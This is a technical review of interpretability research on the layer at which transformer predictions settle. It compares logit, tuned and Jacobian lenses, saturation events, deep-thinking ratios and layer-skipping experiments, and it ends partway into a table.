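Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call the moment when a prediction settles a saturation event. They looked for these events in 2,000 Wikipedia passages by applying the logit lens before and after each feed-forward block. In a 24-layer GPT-2, a feed-forward block before the last layer caused the saturation event in 79% of cases. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 59%. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) also shows saturation events in two Llama 3 models, but only for a single prompt.

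They also asked how a token gets to first place. A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, so they could calculate how much each vector adds to a token's score. Among the ten largest contributions in a GPT-2 block, the one that most raised the score of a token about to saturate added 8.5 on average. For a token about to lose first place, the average was 4.0, and the ten contributions to its score nearly cancelled out, with a mean of 0.1. So a token typically loses first place because other tokens overtake it, not because the block lowers its score. This fits poorly with the suggestion that layers propose candidates and then remove the bad ones, at least for feed-forward blocks.

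In GPT-2, 1.7% of the vectors made extremely large contributions. They were active mostly when the input was at most three tokens long or when the next token was easy to infer, such as a full stop at the end of a sentence. Some of them, in the upper layers, promoted tokens so unlikely that the top of the ranking didn't change. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors carry a finished prediction through to the output. If so, the late layers do something distinctive on easy inputs, which would count against the simplest version of the truncation account, in which they add nothing important. But Geva and colleagues based this interpretation on when the vectors are active and didn't test it by removing them.

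### What happens after the top token settles

Lioubashevski and colleagues extended saturation to lower-ranked tokens. The second-place token saturates at the layer from which it stays in second place, and the same applies to lower places. In the largest GPT-2, on 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five places tended to settle in order, from first to fifth. An image classifier showed the same pattern, as did a speech recogniser for its top three places.

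They propose that the model determines one token, then switches to the task of determining the next. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to identify, from the internal state, which place in the ranking the model was settling. It was right 91.4% of the time, against 20% by chance.

However, the places also settle in order in a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no tasks to switch between. The classifier works there too, with 86.1% accuracy against 33.3% by chance. Two simpler facts could explain much of the ordering. When the top two tokens swap, first and second place both change, so second place will rarely settle before first. And scores get closer together further down the ranking. For many random scores with a roughly normal distribution, the expected gap between the $k$-th and the next is approximately proportional to $1/k$:

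$$\mathbb{E}[s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)}] \approx \frac{c}{k}.$$

The gap below fourth place is then about a quarter of the gap below first place, so a small late update is more likely to swap fourth and fifth place than first and second. The order of saturation may reflect the sizes of these gaps more than the order in which the model computes its predictions.

In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table after seeing labelled example rows. They ran it on 272 datasets and followed its predictions through 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. By layer 9, 72.2% of predictions had reached their final class for good. Another 15.8% left the final class and came back, and most of the rest reached it later. Predictions on harder datasets settled later on average.

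The internal states of the early-settling rows kept changing after layer 9, with a large reorganisation near the output, but a state can change a great deal without affecting the prediction. With a separate readout trained for each layer, accuracy across 72 of the datasets rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer. The late layers mainly helped a minority of rows, those lying between classes, which gained most after layer 9.

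### Determiners, content words and facts

The clearest pattern in ordinary text is that function words and punctuation settle earlier than content words. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four language models and sorted the predicted tokens by part of speech, using 100,000 text openings per category. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first become the lens's top prediction at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so at about layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation are also early. At layer 10, the lens's top token is almost twice as likely to match the final one for function words and punctuation as for content words.

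The earliest layers already favor frequent tokens such as "the", so we can't conclude that "the" takes five layers to compute. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens are among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues ran a test that suggests the lens itself doesn't cause this pattern. They call these early predictions statistical guesses, and about 80% of them change by the last layer.

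We can estimate how much the head start matters from these figures. If 75% of layer-1 predictions are very frequent tokens and 20% of those match the final output, then about 15% of all layer-1 predictions are very frequent tokens that match the final output. Very frequent tokens make up about 33% of outputs, so layer 1 is the first-arrival layer for nearly half of these very frequent outputs (15 out of 33).

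Some of these matches are probably luck, because the model would have favoured "the" anyway. But "the" makes up only 4–5% of Wikipedia, so a survival rate of 20% suggests that the first layer already uses some context, perhaps just the preceding word. The first-arrival layer doesn't distinguish lucky predictions from informed ones. The settling layer shows the same qualitative pattern and is less affected by luck, because a lucky guess has to survive every later layer.

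When the model recalls a fact, the layer at which a token settles varies with the length of the answer and the token's position in it. Gupta and colleagues took questions from MQuAKE, a collection of facts about people, places and organisations, and kept those that the model answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15. In three-token answers, the first token did so at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

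The drop from 27 to 12 is large, but the three tokens pose different problems. To begin "New York City", the model has to retrieve the Statue of Liberty's location. Once "New York" is in the text, it can predict "City" as the end of a familiar phrase. The later tokens may settle earlier because the model no longer needs to look up the fact. The averages also come from different numbers of prompts (409, 846 and 924), so they don't follow one fixed set of answers.

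The gap between one-token and multi-token answers is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more computation because the model has to anticipate the rest. But tokenisers tend to split rare names into several pieces, so long answers may also be less familiar. When the model gave wrong facts, the first token of a long answer no longer settled later than a one-token answer, although the tokens after it still generally settled earlier than it did. If planning ahead were the main cause, I'd expect it to delay wrong names as well. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less computation, which is possible but untested.

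### Gathering the options before choosing

On multiple-choice questions, models seem to work in two stages. Gupta and colleagues gave each model four worked examples followed by a new question, and tracked the rank of each possible answer across the layers. The tasks included MMLU, an exam with options A to D, and a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative". During roughly the first half of the layers, all the valid options rose to the top. The models settled on one of them only after that.

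They tested this by patching between tasks. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, copied the state at the last position before the answer, and pasted it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. When the copy came from an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When it came from a later layer, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

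A switch of this kind is inevitable near the end of the network, so the early-layer result is more informative. There, the model lost its state at that position but still recovered the right set of options, presumably because attention could draw on the examples again. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top. In the fourth, Llama3-8B, the lens put the transition too late because it ranked "neutral", which wasn't an option, highly on sentiment questions and sometimes did the same with a lower-case letter on MMLU questions.

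This is good evidence for two stages, but the stages come from the question format. If gathering the options takes half the layers for every question, the prediction can't settle much earlier even when the question is trivial. The results are averaged over all questions, so they don't show whether the second stage takes more layers for hard ones.

Earlier layers can also favour one answer over another. On the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B favours "positive" on average until the last layer. The prediction for a positive review can therefore appear to settle early even when the sentiment is subtle, while the prediction for a negative one tends to settle late, even if the sentiment is obvious.

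### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a long solution before giving an answer, and found that solutions with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often right. This seems to conflict with the findings above, which link late settling to uncertainty and error.

For each token, their algorithm finds the layer given by their divergence measure, using the logit lens and the threshold of 0.5. If that layer is in about the last 15% of the network, the token counts as a deep-thinking token. Formally, with $c_t$ for the layer recorded at token $t$, $T$ for the number of tokens in the response and $L$ for the number of layers, the deep-thinking ratio is

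$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{\,t : c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L \rceil\,\}.$$

In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, a prediction counts as late if it doesn't settle until layer 31 or later. Predictions of words such as "and" and "is" usually settle much earlier, while predictions of the tokens after "+" or "=" often settle late.

They tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning levels each, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses by ratio into five equal bins, measured the accuracy in each bin, and calculated the correlation between ratio and accuracy across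 the bins.

The deep-thinking ratio's correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations. The best measure of the model's confidence averaged 0.605, and response length averaged −0.594, so longer responses were usually worse. The ratio's correlation was negative only on AIME 2024, for Qwen3-30B-Thinking (−0.657) and GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level (−0.192). At that level, GPT-OSS-20B also had weak correlations on AIME 2025 (0.161) and HMMT 2025 (0.247).

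These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If accuracy rose from 60% to 64% in equal steps across five evenly spaced bins, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but you could infer very little about any single response from the ratio. With only five points, a high correlation can also easily arise by chance. As a rough guide, a correlation over five independent points has to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and 12 of the 32 do.

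A more practical test of the ratio is to use it to choose among answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratios over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. For GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level, this beat a vote among all 48 by 2.0 points on AIME 2025, 0.6 on AIME 2024 and 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond, and tied on HMMT 2025. So the ratio helps a little in choosing among answers to a single question, but the gains are much less dramatic than the correlations.

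The result also depends on how they measured distance. For the same model on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 with the KL divergence. They attribute the difference, perhaps correctly, to the instability of the KL divergence.

### How late settling can go with errors and with right answers

The findings on image classifiers and on reasoning models are compatible because they concern different things. Baldock and colleagues examine whether a single prediction is right and when it settled. Chen and colleagues examine whether the final answer to a problem is right and what share of the tokens leading up to it settled late. A token that settles late may be more likely to be wrong, while a solution with many such tokens may be more likely to succeed because it contains more calculation and less filler.

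For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave a correct and a wrong response to the same geometry problem from AIME 2025. The correct response had 3,725 tokens and a deep-thinking ratio of 19.0%. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and it ended in a guess. It had over five times as many late-settling tokens as the correct response (about 3,850 versus 710), but they were a smaller share of a much longer text.

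So the ratio may partly measure length. Long responses repeat themselves, and repeated material may settle earlier. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" settles late when it first appears and gradually earlier when the model writes it again. Consistent with this, GPT-OSS-120B gets more answers right at higher reasoning levels but has a lower ratio, although its weights are the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each one needs less revision. They also warn that ratios may not be comparable between models or reasoning levels.

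Language models may well resemble the image classifiers at the level of single tokens. Lioubashevski and colleagues took cases where the largest GPT-2's top prediction was wrong and checked whether its second choice was right. The second choice was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. Near-ties could again be the reason that late-settling choices were wrong more often.

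### Different depths at the same confidence

One way to deal with near-ties is to compare words that end up equally probable. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, did this with ten language models and texts for which other researchers had recorded how long people spent reading each word. They used surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. The tuned lens gives the surprisal $s_i$ of the actual next word at each layer $i$, and they calculated the average depth at which it changes:

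$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac12}{L}.$$

If a word's surprisal in a four-layer model goes from 10 to 4, 3, 3 and finally 2, most of the change comes in the first layer, and $D$ is 0.25. If another word's surprisal goes from 10 to 9, 9, 8 and 2, $D$ is 0.75. Both words start and finish at the same surprisal, but the second is poorly predicted for most of the network. $D$ has no threshold and doesn't depend on which token ranks first, so a swap between two nearly tied tokens has little effect on it.

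Among words of middling surprisal in a set of newspaper articles, the largest GPT-2 also resolved some in much later layers than others with the same final surprisal. Differences in final probability therefore can't explain all the differences in depth. But a word could resolve late because it starts further behind, as in the race between "Austin" and "Houston", so these results don't show that late words need more computation.

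People tend to slow down at words that are hard to process, so reading times offer an outside check on difficulty. Riccio and Maturo pooled eight collections of texts and found that people read late-resolving words more slowly than equally surprising early ones, after controlling for length, frequency and the model's uncertainty. The effect was small, and adding $D$ improved predictions of reading time by about a third as much as adding entropy did. It also varied between collections, and when they treated the eight as a sample of possible texts, the average improvement was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.37$). A stricter control was more favourable. In seven of the eight collections, $D$ did better than a version with the layers shuffled. Late resolution is probably related to how hard people find a word, but it's weak evidence about any particular word.

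### The missing comparison

Most of these comparisons involve different outputs. "The" settles before a noun, "City" settles before "New", and "positive" starts out ahead of "negative". Any of these differences could come from the output token itself, such as from how common it is, even if the inputs were equally hard. To learn whether difficulty changes how the model reaches an answer, we need easy and hard inputs that lead to the same token.

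The image study comes closer, because garden birds and odd-looking birds can both end up as "bird". In language models, the repeated token "13" settles at different depths, probably because the model has to work out the answer the first time and can copy it afterwards. But copying can also happen late, as it does with "plasma" in the original logit-lens post.

Among the work covered here, only Lioubashevski and colleagues intervened on pairs of this kind in a language model. They took 200 pairs of positions that shared a context and a final prediction but settled at very different layers, like the two cases of "artist" at layers 25 and 40. They copied the state from layer 25 of the early case into layer 26 of the late one, and "artist" then usually settled at layer 26. States from before the early case had settled almost never had this effect. They interpret this result as evidence of a switch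 that marks the model's first task as finished.

But "artist" already ranked first in the copied state, so the copy carried over a finished answer, which would work under any of the three accounts. It is also unclear whether "artist" was harder to predict at "the" than at "wanted", because the pairs were chosen by their settling layers rather than by difficulty. A better test would set the difficulty in advance, using prompts that need different numbers of steps to reach the same answer, and then compare the layers where the predictions settle.

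## How far the measured layer depends on the reading method

A lens can place the settling layer too early or too late, and some of its errors affect easy inputs more than hard ones. A difference in settling layer between easy and hard prompts could therefore come entirely from the lens rather than the model.

### Answers that the logit lens finds too late

The logit lens works only if the intermediate layers use roughly the coordinates that the unembedding was trained to decode. This apparently isn't true of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. When Belrose and colleagues ran the logit lens on part of a paper's abstract, it showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in an extended version that keeps the model's last layer. The tuned lens decoded plausible predictions from the same states, so those states did contain usable information.

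When the logit lens can't read a stretch of layers, it distorts comparisons between inputs because it delays the detection of early answers most. An equal delay for every answer wouldn't matter much. Suppose an easy answer is present from layer 8 and a hard one from layer 24. A lens that can't read anything before layer 21 would detect them at layers 21 and 24, shrinking the measured gap from 16 layers to 3.

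The lens fails differently on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, from two other open model families. In more than half of their layers, the top-ranked token is often the one the model has just read. If the text repeats a word, as in "very very", the lens could seem to show an early prediction when it is only showing the input.

In *Darkness Visible* too, the logit lens lags the tuned lens most on the earliest predictions. The paper gives the accuracy of both lenses at every layer of its twelve-layer model, with the layers numbered from 0. After layer 0, the tuned lens ranks the correct next token first 9.0% of the time. The logit lens doesn't reach that accuracy until layer 6, where it scores 10.8%. In later layers it lags by less than two layers, and at the last layer the two lenses agree.

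Differences between models are even harder to interpret. Hu measured settling layers in six recent models and found that the share of tokens settling in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. gpt-oss-20B may settle its predictions later, or its middle layers may just be harder to read, and measurements from a single lens can't distinguish the two.

Restricting the answers to a few fixed tokens does not always make the results independent of the reading method. QNLI and QQP have only two possible answers, yet in Belrose and colleagues' data for both tasks, the correlation between settling late and being learned late is positive with the tuned lens and negative with the logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which has models answer yes-or-no questions with one of two single-token labels, found no clear difference when it replaced the logit lens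 with a tuned lens, but this was an exploratory check on 100 held-out prompts with a single random seed.

### Answers that the tuned lens finds too early

The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. It can predict an answer before the model has computed it, because its affine map is trained to match the final output and can use any earlier information that correlates with that output.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the tuned lens and the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts with a known intermediate step. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some of its readings. The logit lens shows only fragments of words below 58%, but above that it shows both "Mars"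 and "red". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens picks up what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind.

The same could happen with "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Capital" and "Dallas" are both associated with "Austin", so a lens that combines those associations could rank "Austin" first before the model has identified Texas. This kind of forecast is most accurate when the right answer is also the obvious one. Predictions for familiar questions could therefore settle early under the tuned lens even if the model takes as many layers to answer them as it takes for unfamiliar ones.

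Belrose and colleagues did test whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They took the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, and searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most. They then looked for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. To remove a direction $v$, they replaced the state's component along it with the average over the dataset. If $r(h, v)$ is the state after this removal, the influence of $v$ is

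$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where $f$ is either the tuned lens or the rest of the model. The two influences had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model.

A second test, on Pythia 160M, measured whether the outputs also change in the same way. It replaced a state's values along the ten most influential directions with those from another input, then compared the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's. The changes were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

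These are good tests of whether the lens depends on features that don't affect the model's output. But a lens that predicts the answer before the model has computed it could also pass them. Suppose the lens predicts "red" from two features, one for questions about colour and one for questions about planets. Removing either feature changes both the lens's prediction and the model's output, because the later layers need both features to compute the answer. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows that the lens and the model rely on the same features, but not that the model has computed the answer by layer 18.

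Training a lens on shuffled targets, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does, wouldn't detect forecasting either. This control measures how well the lens can do when the targets are unrelated to the states, but a forecast uses real information in the state.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from a learned constant that is the same for every text, not from extracting more information about the input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed this constant, the tuned lens's readings became almost identical to the logit lens's. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers, which is slightly too strong because its readings still depend on the model's internal state.

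Some researchers prefer the untrained lens because they want to see intermediate steps that differ from the output. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), for example, uses the logit lens to look for English words inside Llama-2 on prompts whose correct next word is in another language, such as Chinese. A tuned lens would be a poor choice for this because it is trained to turn an English word in the middle layers into the Chinese word the model later outputs.

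Gurnee and colleagues propose a third option, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the state at layer $l$ would change the final state, and averages this over many texts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l).$$

On questions with an intermediate step, removing the J-lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. But in most layers, the J-lens matches the final prediction less closely than even the logit lens does. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small test by a self-described beginner, likewise found that the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens is therefore better for finding intermediate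 steps than for measuring when the output settles. Its readings in early layers aren't definitive either, since a modified version described in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives noticeably different ones.

### Agreement by accident

A lens can also match the final prediction by chance. The first layer of Pythia-6.9B heavily favours very common tokens, so if the final prediction is "the", it may already have ranked first at that layer, before the model had computed anything specific to the text.

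This could look like an effect of difficulty. Suppose a model computes every prediction at layer 20. Before that, its top-ranked token is an uninformed guess from layer 1, which is "the" for a random 30% of prompts and "of" or "and" for the rest. We run the model on 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard prompts, and its final prediction is "the" more often for the easy ones.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
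|---|---|---|
| Final prediction is "the" | 600 | 200 |
| Final prediction is a noun | 400 | 800 |
| Layer 1 already has the final token, by luck | 180 | 60 |
| Average settling layer, all prompts | 16.6 | 18.9 |
| Average settling layer, "the" only | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Average settling layer, nouns only | 20 | 20 |

The lucky predictions settle at layer 1 and all the others at layer 20. Easy prompts therefore appear to settle 2.3 layers earlier on average, although the model does the same work on easy and hard prompts. The difference disappears when we compare only prompts with the same final token, or when we give both groups the same mix of "the" and nouns.

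We can also calculate how much agreement to expect by chance. If $s_l(v)$ is the share of prompts for which token $v$ ranks first at layer $l$, guesses unrelated to the text would match the final output at a rate of

$$\sum_v s_l(v)\,s_L(v).$$

In the example, layer 1's guess is "the" on 30% of prompts and the final prediction is "the" on 40%, so we expect them to agree on 12% of prompts by chance. They do agree on 12% (240 out of 2,000), so layer 1's guess gives no information about the final prediction on individual prompts. In real models, including Pythia-6.9B, agreement is higher than chance.

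Giving the easy and hard prompts the same answer isn't quite enough, because even the first layer can use the prompt's last word. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" is already the top-ranked token after layer 0 when the text ends in "Abraham". Recalling a word pair like this is a legitimate reason for an early prediction, but it could still distort a comparison between prompts that end in different words. The easy and hard prompts should therefore share their last word as well as their answer.

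Gupta and colleagues asked whether the tuned lens itself creates the preference for common tokens. Frequent tokens contribute most to its training loss, so it might learn to decode little else. To check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers.

This is useful evidence, but the lens has no separate parameters for "the". Its matrix and constant act on the whole state, so training on "of", "and" and other common words could also raise the probability it gives "the". A stronger test would reduce the contribution of all the common tokens together.

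They also found that the tuned lens gives tokens about the same average probability in the early layers as the model does in its final output. That doesn't rule out a bias in the rankings, because a lens that returned the overall token frequencies at every position would get all the averages right but rank the same token first every time.

Even a perfect control would not prevent accidental agreement. If the early states really favour "the", an accurate lens will show that, and many final predictions of "the" will still appear to settle early.

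Switching to the logit lens doesn't reliably help. In Gupta and colleagues' models, the tokens it ranks highest in early layers are mostly outside the 1,000 most frequent, probably because it can't decode those layers and most of the vocabulary is rare. In the smallest GPT-2, however, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the final step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, which correlates with the token's log frequency at 0.66. Without these fixed amounts, the median rank of the model's own next token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910. Much of the lens's apparent early success on those 60 prompts therefore came from adding the same amounts regardless of the text.

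### Thresholds and crossing rules

Luck affects the first-arrival layer more than the settling layer, because every extra layer is another chance for the final token to reach the top by accident. If the chance is $p$ at each of $n$ layers, and the layers are independent, the probability of at least one accident is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a common token with $p = 5\%$, this comes to 64% over 20 layers. For a noun with $p = 0.01\%$, it is only 0.2%. The settling layer can instead be too late, because one brief loss of first place near the end resets it. If the token had a 5% chance of losing first place at each of the last ten layers, 40% of predictions would settle later. Real layers aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of each error. An ordering that puts easy inputs before hard ones is more credible if both rules produce it.

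Measures based on the whole distribution need a cut-off, and the deep-thinking ratio of Chen and colleagues needs a second to define where the late layers begin. In the eight-layer "Paris" example, only layers 7 and 8 would count as late. Lowering $g$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the measured layer for "Paris" from 6 to 7, so it becomes a deep-thinking token.

A single threshold may not suit every model. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses almost the same measure but sets the threshold separately for each architecture. Even then, it finds that the measure picks out too many tokens to be informative by itself. The choice of measure can matter just as much. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) follows concepts through the layers with the Jacobian lens, and its two depth measures peak about fifteen layers apart.

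### What a sound measurement needs

The Texas and Dallas prompts are a good starting point because both end in "is" and lead to "Austin", so an early preference for common tokens can't favour one prompt over the other just because of its answer. A full experiment would need many such pairs, including some where the obvious guess is wrong. For example, "Houston" might seem the obvious capital of Texas, and a lens that only predicts the likeliest city would then get it wrong.

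The next step is to measure every pair with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Their errors tend to go in opposite directions, so the measured layers will probably differ, but the order within each pair should stay the same. If "Austin" settles earlier on the Texas prompt under only one lens, the difference may come from the lens.

The experiment also needs an intervention at the measured layer, because neither lens tests what the later layers use. In their survey of methods for studying models' internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend the same kind of causal follow-up for trained readouts. One option is Gurnee and colleagues' swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a state and leaves the rest unchanged.

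Suppose "Austin" appears to settle at layer 12, and we swap the "Austin" and "Atlanta" components there. If the later layers only carry the answer forward, the model should output "Atlanta". If the lens was predicting an answer the model hadn't yet computed, the later layers can still compute "Austin" and restore it. The swap has to keep the components at their natural size, because adding a large enough "Atlanta" component would change the output at almost any layer. A change to "Atlanta" is easier to interpret than no change, since the model may hold a second copy of "Austin" that the swap didn't change.

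## Experiments that vary the difficulty of the problem

Researchers can also set the difficulty in advance, for example by choosing how many facts a model must combine to answer a question, and then check whether different layers become important. The results conflict. Two groups tested Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and general questions and found no sign that harder problems use deeper layers. A third group used short stories about families and found differences of several layers between easier and harder problems.

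### Skipping a layer

The first experiments, from 2025, left out one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. The researchers picked a cut-off point in the text and, at every token up to it, let the residual stream pass through layer $s$ unchanged. After the cut-off, all the layers ran normally. If $\Delta_l$ is what a later layer $l$ normally adds to the stream, and $\tilde\Delta_l$ is what it adds in the altered run, the effect of layer $s$ on layer $l$ is

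$$E(s,l) = \max \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert},$$

where the maximum runs over the tokens after the cut-off. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the network usually changed the later computation a lot, and skipping one in the second half changed it much less.

Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B did, however, change the prediction at the token where it was skipped. The late layers seem to adjust each token's own prediction and pass little on to the tokens that follow. The experiment pooled easy and hard tokens, so it doesn't show whether those adjustments are negligible on easy tokens, as the truncation account requires.

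To compare levels of difficulty, the researchers condensed these effects into a depth score. Let $e_l$ be the average effect of skipping layer $l$. The score is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3. The researchers computed the score for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 20 questions at each number of hops, up to four, in MQuAKE. The score didn't rise with difficulty on either dataset.

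This is fairly direct evidence for the fixed-depth account, but the test could easily miss a real shift. With 20 problems per level, a difference between two levels has to exceed about 0.6 standard deviations to stand out from chance. The score also includes only effects on later tokens, and the cut-off always falls inside the answer. If a model looks up the capital of Texas in layer 20, at the last word of the Dallas prompt, skipping layer 20 there would change "Austin" itself, which the score doesn't include. So the score is least likely to register the last step of a chain, which should move deepest as hops are added.

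The answers weren't matched either. Two-hop and four-hop questions in MQuAKE have different answers, and so do easy and hard competition problems.

### Erasing a state

Residual erasure replaces a state instead of skipping a layer. The researchers overwrote the residual stream at one token, after one layer, with an average state computed over many problems. If the answer stays the same, the later layers no longer need anything from that token's state. In a calculation with several steps, a model that works through the steps in order needs the numbers for the last step in later layers than those for the first. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, later steps didn't use more depth than earlier ones, and erasing the states of earlier tokens in the second half of the network had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they didn't use more for later steps either.

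The researchers concluded that the models process everything with a fixed circuit rather than solving subproblems and combining the results. The experiment doesn't establish this, because erasing a position shows when the information has left it, which may be long before the model uses that information. For example, a model could copy all the numbers to the last position by the middle of the network and then work through them in order there. Erasing the original positions after that would have no effect, even though many steps of the calculation remained.

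### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

If extra layers let a model do new kinds of computation, some states in a deep model should be hard to predict from any state in a shallow one. The same researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map from the small model's state to the large model's state and measured its error. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. They inferred that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

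*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives similar results for small transformers of varying depth trained on the same artificial data. Their layer-by-layer similarity profiles had roughly the same shape regardless of the number of layers, as if each model had spread the same calculation across its layers. Predictions got worse below a minimum depth.

Stretching is a difference between models, whereas our three accounts explain differences between inputs to one model. If the Texas prompt needed only the first third of a computation, "Austin" would be ready at about layer 9 in the 28-layer model and layer 16 in the 48-layer one, and the linear maps would still match layers at the same relative depth. The result is therefore equally consistent with truncation and fixed depth. It also comes from a single pair of language models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

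### Training from scratch, and sharing layers

The fixed pattern might come from the way language models are trained rather than from the transformer itself. To check, the researchers trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems. Some were standard transformers, and others were mixture-of-experts universal transformers (MoEUTs), which are looped transformers that reuse the same layers and choose a few feed-forward blocks for each token. This reuse makes an operation learned for an early step available for a later one.

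All the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and the MoEUTs did so most clearly. A language model normally learns to predict every token, including the numbers in a question, which are impossible to guess. Standard transformers used more of their layers when they were trained to predict only the answers. The MoEUTs used more of their layers even when they were trained to predict the questions too.

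Using more layers didn't always improve results. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the MoEUT got 36% right and the standard transformer 41% when trained to predict the questions. When trained without predicting the questions, the MoEUT got 63% right and the standard transformer 48%.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that a transformer can adapt its depth, but it comes from visual inspection of four examples, and every model got one of them wrong. Training an existing model further had much less effect. After 10,000 steps on the same kind of arithmetic, the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B seemed more important overall, but in individual examples the change appeared only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

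Other changes to training also make late layers matter more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examines models that start shallow and gain layers during training, partly by duplicating existing ones. These models need their late layers, whereas ordinary models can often have late layers removed with only a modest loss in performance. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports higher depth scores for both grown and looped models than for a standard one. But a high depth score isn't evidence that a model adapts its depth to the input. A model that relied heavily on its late layers for every input would also score high, and it would fit the fixed-depth account.

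### From everyday text to contest mathematics

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family, three at each of four sizes. They used HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible ending for an everyday description, GSM8K, and AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest. For each model and dataset, they measured an "effective depth" in three ways:

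- the layer where the layers' additions stop opposing the stream on average and start to point along it
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3

They concluded that effective depth stays largely the same across the three tasks. The table shows the change in effective depth from HellaSwag to AIME, in layers, calculated from their results. Each cell gives the range across the three models of that size.

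| Model size | Total layers | Direction of additions | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
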